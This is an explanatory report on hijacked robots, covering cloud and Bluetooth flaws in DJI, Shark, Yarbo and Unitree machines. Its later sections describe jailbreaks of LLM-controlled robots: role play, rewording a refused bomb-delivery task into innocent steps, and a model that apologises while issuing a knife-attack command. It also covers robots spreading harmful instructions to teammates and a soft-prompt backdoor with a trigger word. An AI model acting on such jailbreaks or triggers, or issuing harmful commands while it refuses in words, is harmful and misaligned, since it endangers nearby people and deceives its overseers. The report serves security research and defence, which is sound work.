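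DJI's account of the repair changed. About half an hour before the demonstration, it told The Verge that it had fixed the problem the previous week. It later said that a first update on 8 February had not reached all its servers and that a second, on 10 February, had completed the fix. By the morning after the demonstration, Azdoufal's app could no longer reach any robots, including his own. DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* says the company discovered the fault itself in late January and found no evidence that anyone misused customers' data. DJI's statement to The Verge was slightly less categorical, attributing nearly all the suspicious activity to researchers testing their own devices, "with only a handful of potential exceptions". Azdoufal doubts that DJI found the fault first.

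He had also reported other flaws. DJI fixed the PIN problem in late February and paid him $30,000 for one discovery, but did not tell The Verge which one. unwire.hk (2026) reported in March that a more serious flaw was still open and that DJI expected to finish the upgrade needed to fix it within a month. The US government later cited the Romo case in its ban on new foreign-made robots.

### Logged in, but not the owner

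A robot vacuum with a phone app usually communicates through its maker's servers so that the app works when the owner is out. For every request, the server should check who is asking (authentication) and whether that person may command this particular robot (authorisation). DJI's servers made the first check but not the second, so any authenticated user could command other people's robots.

Encryption does not close this gap. DJI stressed that it had always encrypted the traffic between the robots and its servers, which prevents outsiders from reading it in transit. But Azdoufal was a legitimate customer with a valid token, and the server decrypted other people's data and sent it to him.

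Shark, an American brand owned by SharkNinja, had a similar fault on a much larger scale. A researcher known as tokay0 found that a digital certificate from one Shark vacuum could authorise commands to others in the same region of Amazon's cloud. He used a vacuum he had bought to take over a second one, drive it around and watch through its camera. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Shark Vacuum Flaw Could Let Attackers Control Other Vacuums Region-Wide* (2026) reports that he counted 1,517,605 Shark serial numbers in one region in 24 hours. Of these, 673,816 sent replies suggesting they would run such commands. He did not try to control them, so the second figure only estimates how many were exposed.

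The Shark case shows why makers have to check ownership on the server. The second vacuum was a newer model whose certificate had the correct limits, but the server still accepted commands to it from an older vacuum whose certificate lacked them. The cloud service of Unitree, which makes humanoid robots, also lacked an ownership check until July 2026.

Amazon's auditing service already flags permissions as broad as Shark's and rates them critical. The Verge reported that South Korean government agencies tested several vacuums in 2025 and found flaws in models from Dreame, Ecovacs and Narwal that exposed camera feeds or photos, while Samsung and LG did well. DJI still cites the Romo's three security certifications in its defence. unwire.hk reasonably questions their value, since a customer with a homemade app could reach thousands of homes.

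An ownership check would not have stopped the Ecovacs intruders if they used stolen passwords, because they would have logged in as the owners. In that case, a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent to the owner's phone, would have been more useful.

Repairs can take months. Tokay0 sent SharkNinja the details on 11 March 2026, and the company had not fixed the flaw when he published them in July. *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) reports that, by his record, the company fixed it on 20 July, and that there is no public evidence of criminal use. The article also describes a new database of published security flaws from a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON. The database has confirmed evidence of a fix for only 127 of 255 flaws specific to robots, compared with 90% of flaws in AI software. Some makers may have fixed flaws without announcing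 it, so the true share for robots is probably more than half.

### A mower driven onto a reporter

A robot vacuum is too light to hurt most people badly. In May 2026, Andreas Makris, a security researcher in Germany, showed that strangers could get the same sort of access to a heavier machine, a tracked yard robot made by Yarbo that takes a mower attachment. Every robot had the same master password, and the messaging system was so poorly protected that access to one robot in effect gave access to all, according to Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026). Makris estimated that about 11,000 were in use. He could also obtain the owners' locations, email addresses and Wi-Fi passwords.

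The test took place outside a family home in upstate New York. In *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower*, Hollister describes lying on the ground while Makris steered the mower towards him from nearly 6,000 miles away. It climbed onto his chest before Makris stopped it, and Hollister was unhurt.

This was a staged test with a volunteer who did not move out of the way. TechRadar says hackers could in theory switch on the blades remotely, so the test is stronger evidence that they can steer the mower than that they can make it cut. Still, any obstacle detection the mower had did not keep it off a man lying in plain view. Hollister's safety depended on Makris and on the connection to Germany.

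Makris also said that pressing the mower's emergency stop would not have kept him out, because he could send another command to turn it back on, according to Futurism's *Hacker Takes Over Robot Lawnmower, Runs Over Innocent Man*. On a factory machine, the emergency stop button normally stays pressed until someone releases it by hand, and the machine cannot restart before then. If Makris is right, Yarbo's button did not prevent a stranger from restarting the mower remotely. None of the reports describes him trying this during the test.

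Yarbo ignored Makris when he first contacted it, and he then went to The Verge. After the article appeared, the company apologised, said it had temporarily disabled remote access and promised software updates, according to Origo's *Tízezernél is több fűnyírót irányíthatnak távolról a hackerek* (2026). Azdoufal had defended going public early by arguing that the official procedure would have left the DJI flaw open for longer. The delays at Yarbo and Shark give his argument some support, but publishing a flaw before it is fixed also alerts anyone who wants to exploit it.

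A mower can be dangerous without a hijacker. *Mova LiDAX Pro 800 Review* (Davis, 2026) found that a different company's small mower avoided obstacles so badly that it could be a safety hazard. If a mower's sensors are unreliable during ordinary mowing, owners can't rely on them to prevent a collision when a stranger is steering.

### What a stranger could do with each machine

The damage a hijacker could do depends on the robot's mass, speed and tools. The Yarbo weighs 229 pounds with its mower attachment, according to Consumer Reports. 1X's home humanoid, NEO, weighs 66 pounds and can lift 154, according to Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for NEO, a Consumer Humanoid Home Robot*. The table uses these weights and a typical round figure of 4 kg for the vacuum. It compares all three at 0.5 m/s, a slow walking pace, with energy of motion calculated as ½mv².

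| Machine | Mass | Energy at 0.5 m/s | Weight resting on a person | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum | 4 kg | 0.5 joules | 39 N | Brushes and suction |
| Yarbo with mower | 104 kg | 13 joules | up to 1,020 N | Blades |
| NEO | 30 kg | 3.7 joules | up to 294 N | Two hands |

A stranger could use a hijacked robot vacuum to frighten a pet or trip someone at the top of the stairs. He would gain more from its camera, microphone and floor plan, which could show him when the house is empty.

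The mower has 26 times the vacuum's kinetic energy at the same speed. It also weighs about three times as much as the G1 humanoid, which weighs 340 N and could injure a child it fell on. The blades make the mower more dangerous than its energy or weight suggests, because a hijacker who could run them could injure someone even with the mower moving slowly.

A humanoid is lighter than the mower, but the table understates the danger because a humanoid's arms can move faster than its body and its hands can pick up objects in the kitchen. NEO's first abilities include fetching things and opening doors, so a hijacker might do the most harm by letting an accomplice into the house. This would probably be hard to do well. In demonstrations NEO was slow and made many mistakes, even though it frequently relied on 1X's own remote operators, according to Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for NEO Home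 Robot as Teleoperation Raises Privacy Questions*.

### What the owner notices, and what she can do

The Ecovacs intruders revealed themselves by shouting, but a quieter intruder would be hard to notice. A vacuum often starts and changes direction on its own, so a stranger's command looks like ordinary cleaning. If the intruder only watches, the robot behaves as usual and sends its normal reports to the maker, whose server passes him a copy. Swenson could see in his app that someone else was using the camera, but an owner has to open the app at the right moment to see this, and the maker's app may not show it.

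The owner cannot repair the fault because it is on the maker's servers. Digital Trends' *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk* could only suggest that Shark owners disconnect their vacuums from Wi-Fi until SharkNinja acted.

The quickest way to stop a vacuum in an emergency is to pick it up. Its camera and microphone will still work, so the next step is to switch it off, ideally with a switch that cuts the battery without relying on software. Disconnecting the robot from the internet also ends a stranger's control through the cloud, but it does not remove anything the stranger has already installed. This matters with flaws like Shark's, which let an intruder run their own commands on the robot's computer.

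A 104 kg mower is too heavy to lift out of the way, and reaching for its power switch brings a hand close to the blades, so it is sensible to move away first. Turning off the home router may not help, because the Yarbo connects by 4G as well as Wi-Fi, according to SlashGear's *Attack Of The Killer Lawnmowers*. While Yarbo worked on its updates, Origo advised owners to block all internet access to the mower and steer it from a phone by Bluetooth.

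### A home humanoid with remote staff

The maker's employees still have access even if the ownership check is perfect. Kevin Finisterre, a security researcher who commented on the Romo case, pointed out that storing data on American servers does not prevent DJI's staff in China from reading it. 1X offers employee access as a feature of its NEO robot. When the robot does not know how to do a chore, the owner can schedule a session for a 1X employee, called an Expert, to guide it remotely. 1X's *NEO* gives laundry as an example.

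Early buyers of 1X's home robot pay $20,000, or $499 a month, and must accept remote human control and data collection in their homes. According to 1X, its operators need the owner's approval, see people only as blurred shapes and must respect no-go zones that the owner sets in the app. The owner consents when buying the robot and again before an operator takes over, but children and guests don't consent at either point, so their privacy depends on the blurring.

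These limits help against a careless or curious employee, but how well they protect against a hijacker depends on whether they run on the robot or on 1X's servers. A stranger who breaks into the servers sees blurred people if the robot blurs the images before sending them, but he may get the original video if the servers do the blurring. Similarly, a no-go zone keeps an intruder from steering the robot into a bedroom only if the robot itself enforces the zone.

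It is unclear how many homes have a NEO. OODA Loop reports that 1X plans to deliver the robot by December 2026 and has not specified which tasks NEO will do without human help. Contrary Research's *1X* says the first consumer deployments have already begun. Both can be true if 1X started with a small group of early customers.

It is also unclear whether an owner can stop NEO without the network. A spoken "stop" might work offline, since NEO runs a language model on board, but it would not be a true emergency stop. A stop in an app that works through 1X's servers would only be a remote disable. To stop a hijacked robot, the owner would need an emergency stop on the robot itself or on a handheld control with a direct link to it. Buyers have good reason to ask 1X about this before paying the deposit on a $20,000 robot that strangers will sometimes steer around the house.

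## Unitree humanoids and robot dogs taken over by security researchers

Home humanoids are still rare, so the best evidence about hijacked humanoids comes from machines used by universities, laboratories and show operators. Nearly all of it concerns Unitree, the Chinese company that made most of the robots in the accidents at shows. Between March 2025 and August 2026, several groups of security researchers published security flaws they had found in its robot dogs and humanoids. In their demonstrations, one humanoid struck a mannequin and another swung its fist as it rushed at a reporter.

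Unitree's record looks bad partly because researchers can afford its robots, according to Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. A maker may have no published flaws simply because nobody has examined its robots. The security research firm DARKNAVY took control of a robot dog from another Chinese maker, Deep Robotics, in only an hour, as Qiao reports in *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (2025).

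### A hidden tunnel in a robot dog

The first case concerned the Go1, a robot dog that sells for less than $4,000 in the United States. In March 2025, Kevin Finisterre and Andreas Makris, who later drove the Yarbo mower onto a reporter, published evidence that the dog contained an undocumented remote-access service. The group Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!) issued the official disclosure, *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), named for the flaw's number in a public register. The disclosure says the service started whenever the dog was switched on and opened a tunnel, a connection that gets through the firewall around a home or office network.

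Anyone with the right access key could control the dog from anywhere and use it to reach other computers on the same network. Security researchers call a hidden entrance like this a backdoor. This one is an ordinary program, unrelated to the hidden behaviours that can be trained into an AI model.

SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs* reports that the researchers obtained a working key and found that 1,919 devices worldwide had used the service at some point, though only two were still active. They could open the live cameras of active dogs without logging in. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) adds that an intruder could also see where the dogs were, and could fully control any dog whose owner had not changed the default password.

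Owners had no chance to refuse the service, and Makris and Finisterre could not tell whether Unitree had hidden it deliberately or left it in through carelessness. They found remains of an older tunnel program and an unfinished payment page. These would fit an abandoned plan to sell remote control as a service, but they don't rule out spying.

### One Bluetooth key for every robot

On 20 September 2025, Makris and Finisterre disclosed a flaw in two Unitree humanoids, the G1 and H1, and two robot dogs, the Go2 and B2. IEEE Spectrum knew of no earlier major public attack on a commercial humanoid. The flaw affected all four models because Unitree builds their software from the same original code, according to *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the official record from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

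The flaw was in the setup process. A new owner uses Bluetooth to send the robot the name and password of a Wi-Fi network. Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China* explains that Unitree encrypted these messages but built the same key into every unit. Anyone who extracted the key from one robot could pose as an authorised user of all the others. The robot also did not check that it had received only a network name and password, so an intruder could add commands. The robot ran them as root, the account that has full control of a computer.

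The attacker had to be within Bluetooth range, typically a few tens of metres at most, but did not need to touch the robot or know a password. The published demonstration only made a robot restart. Makris said an intruder could also install software that stole data and stopped the owner from updating the robot. He was especially worried about the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing a Go2. He and Finisterre had tried to warn the force before publishing but got no reply.

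### A takeover by voice

That autumn, two DARKNAVY researchers, Qu Shipei and Xu Zikai, took over a Unitree humanoid by speaking to it at GEEKCon, a hacking competition in Shanghai. Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025) reports that the robot cost about 100,000 yuan ($14,200) and that they exploited a flaw in the AI agent that turned speech into actions. They then had a hijacked robot strike a mannequin on stage, according to Winsome Marketing's *Chinese Researchers Hack Humanoid Robots With Voice Commands*. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* reports that the first robot used short-range wireless signals to take over a second one that had no network connection.

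This jailbreak had an unusually large effect because the language model could run operating system commands with full privileges. The robot had no barrier between the program that processes speech and the software that controls everything else. With such a barrier, a cleverly worded sentence might have made the robot wave at the wrong moment, but it would not have given the speaker control of the whole computer.

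These accounts of the competition are brief and second-hand. GEEKCON's own page confirms that Qu and Xu won a special award for hijacking robots through several previously unknown flaws. It also shows that their employer, DARKNAVY, organises the event, and that contestants may not publish details until the makers have fixed the flaws. This rule protects owners but prevents outsiders from checking the result.

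Better evidence came in December 2025, when Qu took over a Unitree humanoid in front of a reporter from the Chinese news outlet Yicai. After about a minute, the light on its head changed from blue to red and the robot stopped responding to its controller. It then rushed at the reporter on Qu's command, swinging its fist. Xiao Xuangan, a colleague of Qu's, said the hacker first gains control remotely, then bypasses the official controller and drives the motors directly.

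The three men gave more details later that month at the 39th Chaos Communication Congress (39C3), a hacker conference in Hamburg. They had found that the G1's radio remote, which resembles a game controller, used no encryption and only very weak authentication, according to heise's *39C3*. In a recorded demonstration, an attacker steered a G1 without having touched it or having its pairing password. The team also modified the software of the cheaper G1 Air, in which Unitree had disabled some movements, and made a robot punch a test dummy when it heard a codeword. They needed two weeks to get past the protection on that software.

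The radio attack works only at close range, but Qu's abstract for the talk *Skynet Starter Kit* also describes a flaw in the cloud service Unitree used to manage its robots. According to the abstract, combining this flaw with the attack on the AI agent gave the researchers a way to control "any Unitree robot connected to the Internet", including its camera and speaker. If this is correct, the cloud flaw was much more serious than any of the Bluetooth flaws. The claim rests on the researchers' understanding of the system, since they obviously did not take over every robot.

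They also said Unitree had sold more than 50,000 G1s. This is hard to believe, because it is nearly four times Omdia's estimate of humanoid shipments by all makers in 2025. The 50,000 may include robot dogs.

### Altered updates and a button on the controller

Two more disclosures followed in February 2026. The first, CVE-2026-1442, concerned firmware, the built-in software that a maker updates. Unitree encrypted its updates, but outsiders could obtain the material needed to decrypt them, so they could alter an update and the robot would still accept it. According to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, the flaw appeared to affect all Unitree products on sale at the time. Encryption hides an update's contents but does not prove who made it, so the robots also needed a reliable way to check the source, such as a digital signature.

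According to NVD's entry for this flaw, nobody had publicly described a way to install an altered update without the owner's knowledge. An attacker would therefore have to trick the owner into installing one or first get into the robot another way.

The second disclosure concerned the Go2 dog. In *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, Laflamme (2026) describes how he and another researcher, Ruikai, spent a week examining one they had bought themselves and found two ways to run their own code as root. One worked because the dog accepted certain internal messages without a login, and the other because it ran stored actions from the owner's phone app even if someone had tampered with them.

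In both demonstrations, the planted code ran when someone pressed a chosen button on the dog's handheld controller. The code was persistent, so the attacker did not have to be there when it ran. An operator could set off the attacker's code with the same device he would use to regain control of the dog.

### Laflamme's two routes into the G1

Olivier Laflamme then spent about three months on the G1 EDU, the version for research and education, and published two more flaws on 27 August 2026. He reproduced them on four robots, according to Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026).

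The first flaw, a combination of weaknesses described in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), let anyone on the robot's network run commands as root without logging in. Laskov explains in *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots* (2026) that an attacker could connect by cable or through the robot's own Wi-Fi network.

The second attack began over Bluetooth. A stranger nearby could ask the robot for an encrypted copy of its secret key, which only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt. The service did this for any logged-in Unitree account, even one with no connection to that robot. With the key and a further programming error in the robot's Bluetooth software, Laflamme gained full control. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* gives this flaw a severity of 7.7 out of 10, below the 8.7 that INCIBE gives the network flaw, although the Bluetooth attack received more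 attention.

Some reports overstate how many robots were at risk. Laflamme's title, reproduced in Novel Bits' *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026), refers to "Any Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot". The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) notes that Unitree sells the G1 and the G1 EDU as separate models, and that nobody had confirmed the flaws in its other robots.

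### What an intruder can switch off

Both of Laflamme's routes lead to what Unitree calls the Locomotion PC, the computer that runs the G1's motors, camera and speaker. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes his warning that an intruder who controls this computer can disable collision detection and other safety checks. He says the robot weighs about 90 lb (41 kg), though the standard G1 weighs 35 kg, and that it would do serious damage if it ran into a child.

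This is his assessment of what root access allows, and he also lists spying, altering the robot's AI models and stealing the robot by walking it away. DARKNAVY's demonstrations are more direct evidence that a hijacker can make a humanoid hit something. If the speed limits are also set in software on that computer, the intruder can remove them and make the robot's limbs hit harder.

A hijacker who imitates the radio remote has roughly the same powers as the operator, and any collision checks in the robot's software should keep working. But if the hijacker has root access to the main computer, they can rewrite those checks.

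Most of the usual ways to stop a robot become unreliable after the second kind of takeover. The intruder can block a stop command from a phone app because software he controls handles the command. The handheld controller may fail for the same reason, as it did in front of the Yicai reporter. A protective stop also fails if it relies on the robot's main computer to detect the person and halt the motors. Laflamme's warning suggests that at least some of the G1's checks work this way.

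A hard-wired emergency stop, a separate safety controller or a battery switch would still work. But someone would have to reach a button on the robot while it was swinging its arms, so a wireless emergency stop with its own receiver would be safer.

The Vision 60, a robot dog made by the American company Ghost Robotics and used by the armed forces, receives its emergency stop over the network like any other command. Researchers in Spain found that anyone connected to its internal Wi-Fi could steer it and trigger the stop without logging in, Modern Robotics & A.I. reports. Through another flaw, an attacker on the local network could cut off the real operator and keep them from regaining control. The attacker could then stop the dog or keep it moving against the operator's wishes. An advisory from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, listed no fix.

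As Makris warned, planted software could also restart when the robot does, so after a hijack the owner should keep the robot switched off until someone has checked or replaced its software.

### Whether a hijack can spread from robot to robot

Security researchers call an attack "wormable" if each hijacked machine can attack the next one without human help. Makris and Finisterre said their Bluetooth flaw had this property, and Makris said an attacker could gain "an army of robots". Laflamme went further and built a working attack of this kind, in which a hijacked G1 automatically attacked another G1 in Bluetooth range. He tried it on two robots in the same room. In the GEEKCon demonstration, a hijacked robot also spread the takeover to another robot.

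These tests show that a hijack can pass from one robot to the next, but they provide little evidence about how far it would get. For an outbreak to grow, each hijacked robot has to pass the attack to more than one other on average. If it meets n vulnerable robots before someone cleans it, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, the average number of new takeovers is

R = n × p

A robot that works alone in a restaurant meets no others, so R is zero. In a warehouse where each robot comes near 20 others, a success rate of only 10% means each hijacked robot takes over two more (R = 2), and the hijack would spread until there were no robots left to take over. It would reach another site only if someone carried a hijacked robot there. This could happen with rented robots that travel between shows, but most of the robots they met would need to be the same model with the same flaw.

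Paganini worries about warehouses, laboratories and campuses where dozens of G1s work close together. This concern is reasonable, although a local outbreak would be much smaller than the worldwide one that the word "worm" suggests.

An attack using the 2025 flaw could probably spread between robots more easily than one using Laflamme's. All units shared one key in 2025, so a hijacked robot could attack its neighbours without obtaining another. In 2026 it had to get each neighbour's key from Unitree's cloud, so the company could stop the spread by changing its server. It did this in July, and Laflamme says the change stopped his demonstration from working. An attacker would now need access to an account linked to the target robot, or a key obtained before the fix.

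Owners cannot rely on keeping a robot offline, because the second robot at GEEKCon was taken over without a network connection. They would also have to turn off their robot's short-range radios.

An attacker who wants many robots at once has less need for a worm if the maker's cloud is insecure. The missing check at DJI exposed thousands of vacuums without any vacuum infecting another, and the cloud flaw that DARKNAVY described could have done the same to Unitree's robots. A mass takeover therefore seems most likely to come through the maker's servers, which the maker can also repair for everyone at once.

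### Repairs, rewards and criticism

Unitree's repairs vary from a quick change on a server to a problem that owners of existing robots can't expect to see fixed.

| Flaw | State of repair |
|---|---|
| Hidden tunnel in the Go1 (March 2025) | Unitree cancelled the known access key within two days; the tunnel program stays on the dog until the owner removes it |
| Shared Bluetooth key (September 2025) | The official record lists G1 software up to version 1.4.4 as vulnerable, so later versions probably contain a fix |
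| Unencrypted radio remote of the G1 (December 2025) | Unitree says that only the next generation of hardware can fix it |
| Alterable firmware updates (February 2026) | The official record mentions no fix |
| Missing ownership check in the cloud (August 2026) | Unitree fixed it on its server in July 2026, before publication |
| Flaws in the G1 EDU's own software (August 2026) | Version 1.5.5.0, released on 1 September 2026, reportedly blocks the attack |

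The fix for the shared Bluetooth key did not keep the G1 secure for long. Хакер reports that Laflamme's flaws affect the G1 EDU from version 1.4.5, the next number after the last version on the earlier list. The newest repair, version 1.5.5.0, is also uncertain because Laflamme told readers about it without testing it himself. In late August, The Hacker News could not find any guidance from Unitree on which version owners needed.

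Makris and Finisterre contacted Unitree about the Bluetooth flaw in May 2025, made little progress and stopped getting replies in July. They published their findings in September. Nine days later Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. Mayoral-Vilches said the company had "simply ignored prior security disclosures", which he called the wrong way to work with researchers.

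The researchers were less careful with the Go1. They had mentioned a suspected backdoor to Unitree on Twitter in December 2023, but they published their evidence on 21 March 2025 and emailed the company only the next day, according to AHA!'s timeline. Anyone who saw the evidence that day could have started looking for the key before Unitree received the email.

Unitree's relationship with security researchers had improved by 2026. The company had set up a security department in the second half of 2025, while Deep Robotics and another maker, EngineAI, still had none in December, according to Qiao. Laflamme reported the cloud flaw in May 2026, and Unitree fixed it in about two months. He described working with its security team as close to ideal. The company paid him $4,000 for the Bluetooth attack and $1,000 for the network attack, and his rewards later reached $6,700.

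The reward is small for three months of work on a robot that costs about $20,000, and it is less than a quarter of what DJI paid Azdoufal for one discovery. Unitree's quick repair matters more to owners than the size of the reward, and it is a clear improvement on the company's silence in 2025.

At 39C3, DARKNAVY's researchers concluded that Unitree had protected its intellectual property better than its customers. The company had put its motion software behind an elaborate layer of protection, with about 80 custom instructions, but had left the radio remote unencrypted. The researchers contrasted Unitree with Boston Dynamics, the American maker of the robot dog Spot, which had published detailed security plans.

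The robotics engineer Lin Yipei told Yicai that about 80% of Unitree's robot dogs went to research, education and consumers in the previous year. He said makers often leave remote login and direct motor control open on such machines because developers need these functions to find faults and make changes quickly. Car makers usually turn them off before mass production.

This explains some of the flaws. A research laboratory may want a simple default password and a way to send commands straight to the motors. Other flaws were ordinary security mistakes that benefit no laboratory. Unitree's cloud could give a robot's key to a stranger, and a stranger could imitate the robot's remote control. Developer access is also harder to justify when the same robots perform for children or patrol with the police.

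Owners can do little about flaws in the robot itself. Mayoral-Vilches advised them to turn off Bluetooth and connect their robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks. "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real," he said. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, from the Czech university institute CIIRC, says that this voids Unitree's warranty. When researchers tried to stop the G1 from sending data to remote servers, the robot automatically restarted the programs that send it. The institute says that the evidence for these transmissions comes mainly from two studies by Alias Robotics, and that nobody has replicated it on a large scale. It recommends that most organisations keep the robot on a separate network with no direct internet access, and accepts that a G1 kept completely offline loses some of the functions its owner bought it for.

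## Robots run by language models that were talked or trained into harm

If a language model plans a robot's actions, the robot can do harm even without the flaws in radio links, cloud servers and ordinary software that people used to hijack Unitree's robots. Even DARKNAVY's takeover by voice depended on such a flaw, because the language model could control the whole computer. Without one, a user may still talk the model into a harmful plan, or somebody may tamper with its training before the owner first switches the robot on. Nearly all the evidence for this comes from experiments, most of them by university researchers.

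### From a sentence to a list of commands

A language model plans by turning a request, such as the order to bring a knife, into calls to the robot's ready-made skills. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement as a loop, because the sensors report the result of each action and the model can then correct its plan.

The model gets its information about the robot from a system prompt, a standing instruction that the maker writes and users don't normally see. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues obtained the system prompt of Unitree's Go2 robot dog. The prompt listed 24 functions the model could call, such as walking a given distance, sitting down and taking a picture.

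A robot is harder to jailbreak than a chatbot because the attack must produce commands that the robot recognizes, not just harmful text. Robey and colleagues found that a program for jailbreaking chatbots often produced calls to functions that did not exist, including one for detonating a bomb.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *BadRobot*, tried 100 jailbreak texts of five common kinds on a robot planner that used GPT-4-turbo. Plain harmful requests led to harmful actions 25% of the time, while the jailbreak texts succeeded only 1% to 14% of the time, depending on the kind. The model sometimes agreed to the request but stopped acting as a robot controller, so it issued no commands.

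A spoken refusal gives little protection, however. In many systems the model fills in two fields, one with words for the loudspeaker and one with function calls, and only the function calls go to the motors. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-3.5-turbo to attack a person with a knife, the model wrote an apology in the first field and the command to move the knife to the person in the second.

They believe this happens because safety training uses mostly ordinary language and little code, so models refuse more reliably when writing sentences than when writing commands. This is plausible, but their experiments measure the gap without establishing its cause.

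### Two jailbreak experiments from 2024

Robey's team, at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote a program called RoboPAIR that searches for jailbreaks automatically. One language model writes a request, and the robot's model answers it. Two other models then judge the answer, one scoring how harmful it is and the other checking whether the robot could run it. The first model rewrites the request and the process repeats, for up to ten rounds. The successful requests often presented the task as fiction, such as a scene in a film.

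The researchers tested three systems. They commanded the Go2 by voice through its phone app. The Jackal, a wheeled robot from Clearpath Robotics, used GPT-4o as its planner. They tested Dolphins, a driving model from Nvidia, on short video clips without a car. They chose seven harmful tasks for each system, such as hitting a pedestrian or blocking an emergency exit, and tried each task five times. The table gives each system's successes out of 35 attempts.

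| Way of asking | Dolphins | Jackal | Go2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Same task with fewer details, after a refusal | 35 | 32 | 34 |
| Fixed jailbreak text | 33 | 30 | 31 |
| Chatbot jailbreak program | 9 | 5 | 17 |
| RoboPAIR | 35 | 35 | 35 |

The attack in the second row is more worrying than RoboPAIR, whose perfect score attracted the most attention, because it needs no special program. In one task, the researchers told the Go2 to deliver a bomb on its back by walking forward one metre and sitting down. When it refused, they asked it only to walk forward a metre and sit down. Requests of this kind worked 34 times out of 35, even though the earlier request was still in the model's memory and showed what the movements were for.

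A success on the Go2 meant the dog made the requested movements. Walking a metre and sitting down is harmless unless a real bomb is involved, so the table measures how often the systems complied, not how often anyone would have been hurt. Robey and colleagues conclude that these robots are unsafe even when nobody deliberately tries to deceive them, since a thinly disguised request is enough.

The Go2's function list also contained a command that switched off obstacle avoidance. When a jailbroken plan used it, the robot dog would walk into whatever stood in its path. Unitree had let the language model control this protection, so anyone who could jailbreak the model could also switch it off. A safety controller separate from the language model would have kept working after a jailbreak.

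Zhang and colleagues wrote 277 requests for harmful physical actions, from injuring people to fraud, and tried three ways of getting a model to accept them. They asked it to play a bad robot, exploited mismatches between what it said and the commands it gave the robot, or described the harmful act as a series of innocent-sounding movements. For example, a model that refused to poison someone agreed to put the poison in the person's mouth.

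Plain requests succeeded 25% of the time with GPT-4-turbo. Role play raised the success rate to 83%, exploiting the gap between words and commands raised it to 66%, and rewording raised it to 65%. The three methods worked less often on GPT-4o, a newer model, but still succeeded between 45% and 54% of the time. Models also differed in which kinds of harmful request they refused. GPT-4-turbo, for example, accepted 24% of plain requests to injure someone but 79% of those for sabotage.

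The team then connected GPT-4-turbo to real robot arms. The arms carried out 68.57% of the harmful commands when the researchers used their methods, and 22.85% when they asked plainly. The lower rate matters to ordinary owners because those requests were openly harmful and used no tricks.

Videos from outside laboratories are weaker evidence. In *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots*, Choi mentions a YouTuber who used a voice command to make the Thermonator, a robot dog with a flamethrower built on a Go2, shoot flames at him. A 2025 video shows a humanoid firing a BB gun at its owner. Such videos can show that a robot fired, but not how many attempts came before or whether a person was steering it, so they can't be used to estimate how often such requests succeed.

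### One robot that misleads its team

The models in these two experiments are now old, so their failure rates may not hold for current ones. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) included newer models, among them GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise*. They also studied a new problem. Robots that work as a team message one another in ordinary language, so a robot that someone has talked into harm can pass the harmful instruction on.

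In one set of experiments, the attacker could talk to only one robot in a team. Once misled, that robot persuaded others to leave their patrol zones in a warehouse, to use their cameras where hospital patients expected privacy, or to take the dangerous cargo they were escorting into a crowded area. In the fastest cases, every robot in the team had accepted the instruction after three rounds of messages.

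The researchers report that "obedience" reached 1.00, the highest possible score. This sounds like a robot that does whatever the attacker wants, but their definition is narrower:

obedience = commands accepted and carried out / commands accepted

A robot that refuses nine commands out of ten and carries out the tenth would also score 1.00, so the score is a poor measure of how often a model refuses. The measure of spread, which reached 0.90 out of 1, is also a best case. The experiment shows that harmful instructions can spread through a team, but these top scores do not measure how often this would happen with a recent model.

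The teams had no protection against a trusted member that was wrong. Checking the sender's identity would not help, because the message comes from a real teammate. An owner also cannot switch off the channel that carries the message, because the robots need that channel for their work. A better defence is for each robot to check its next action against safety rules, whoever asked for it.

### A trigger word in the kitchen

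The attackers described so far had to talk a normal model into something it would usually refuse. If the model already has a backdoor, one word can be enough. At Binghamton University in New York State, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues built such a backdoor for household robots (*MuTRAP*, 2025).

Their method uses a common way of adapting a language model to a particular job. The large model stays unchanged on a central server. With every request, each robot sends a small set of extra learned numbers, called a soft prompt, to suit the model's plans to a setting such as a kitchen. The researchers tampered only with the soft prompt's training. They used ordinary household tasks, plus copies of some tasks with a made-up trigger word and a harmful plan. With the resulting soft prompt, the model gave the correct plan unless the trigger word was present, in which case it gave the harmful one.

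An attacker would need to supply the training examples or have access to where the soft prompt is trained. A contractor who adapts robots for hotels would have this access, but a passer-by would not. The attacker does not need to touch the robot or the central server. The trigger word must later appear in a request, so the attacker must also be able to instruct the robot or get somebody else to say the word.

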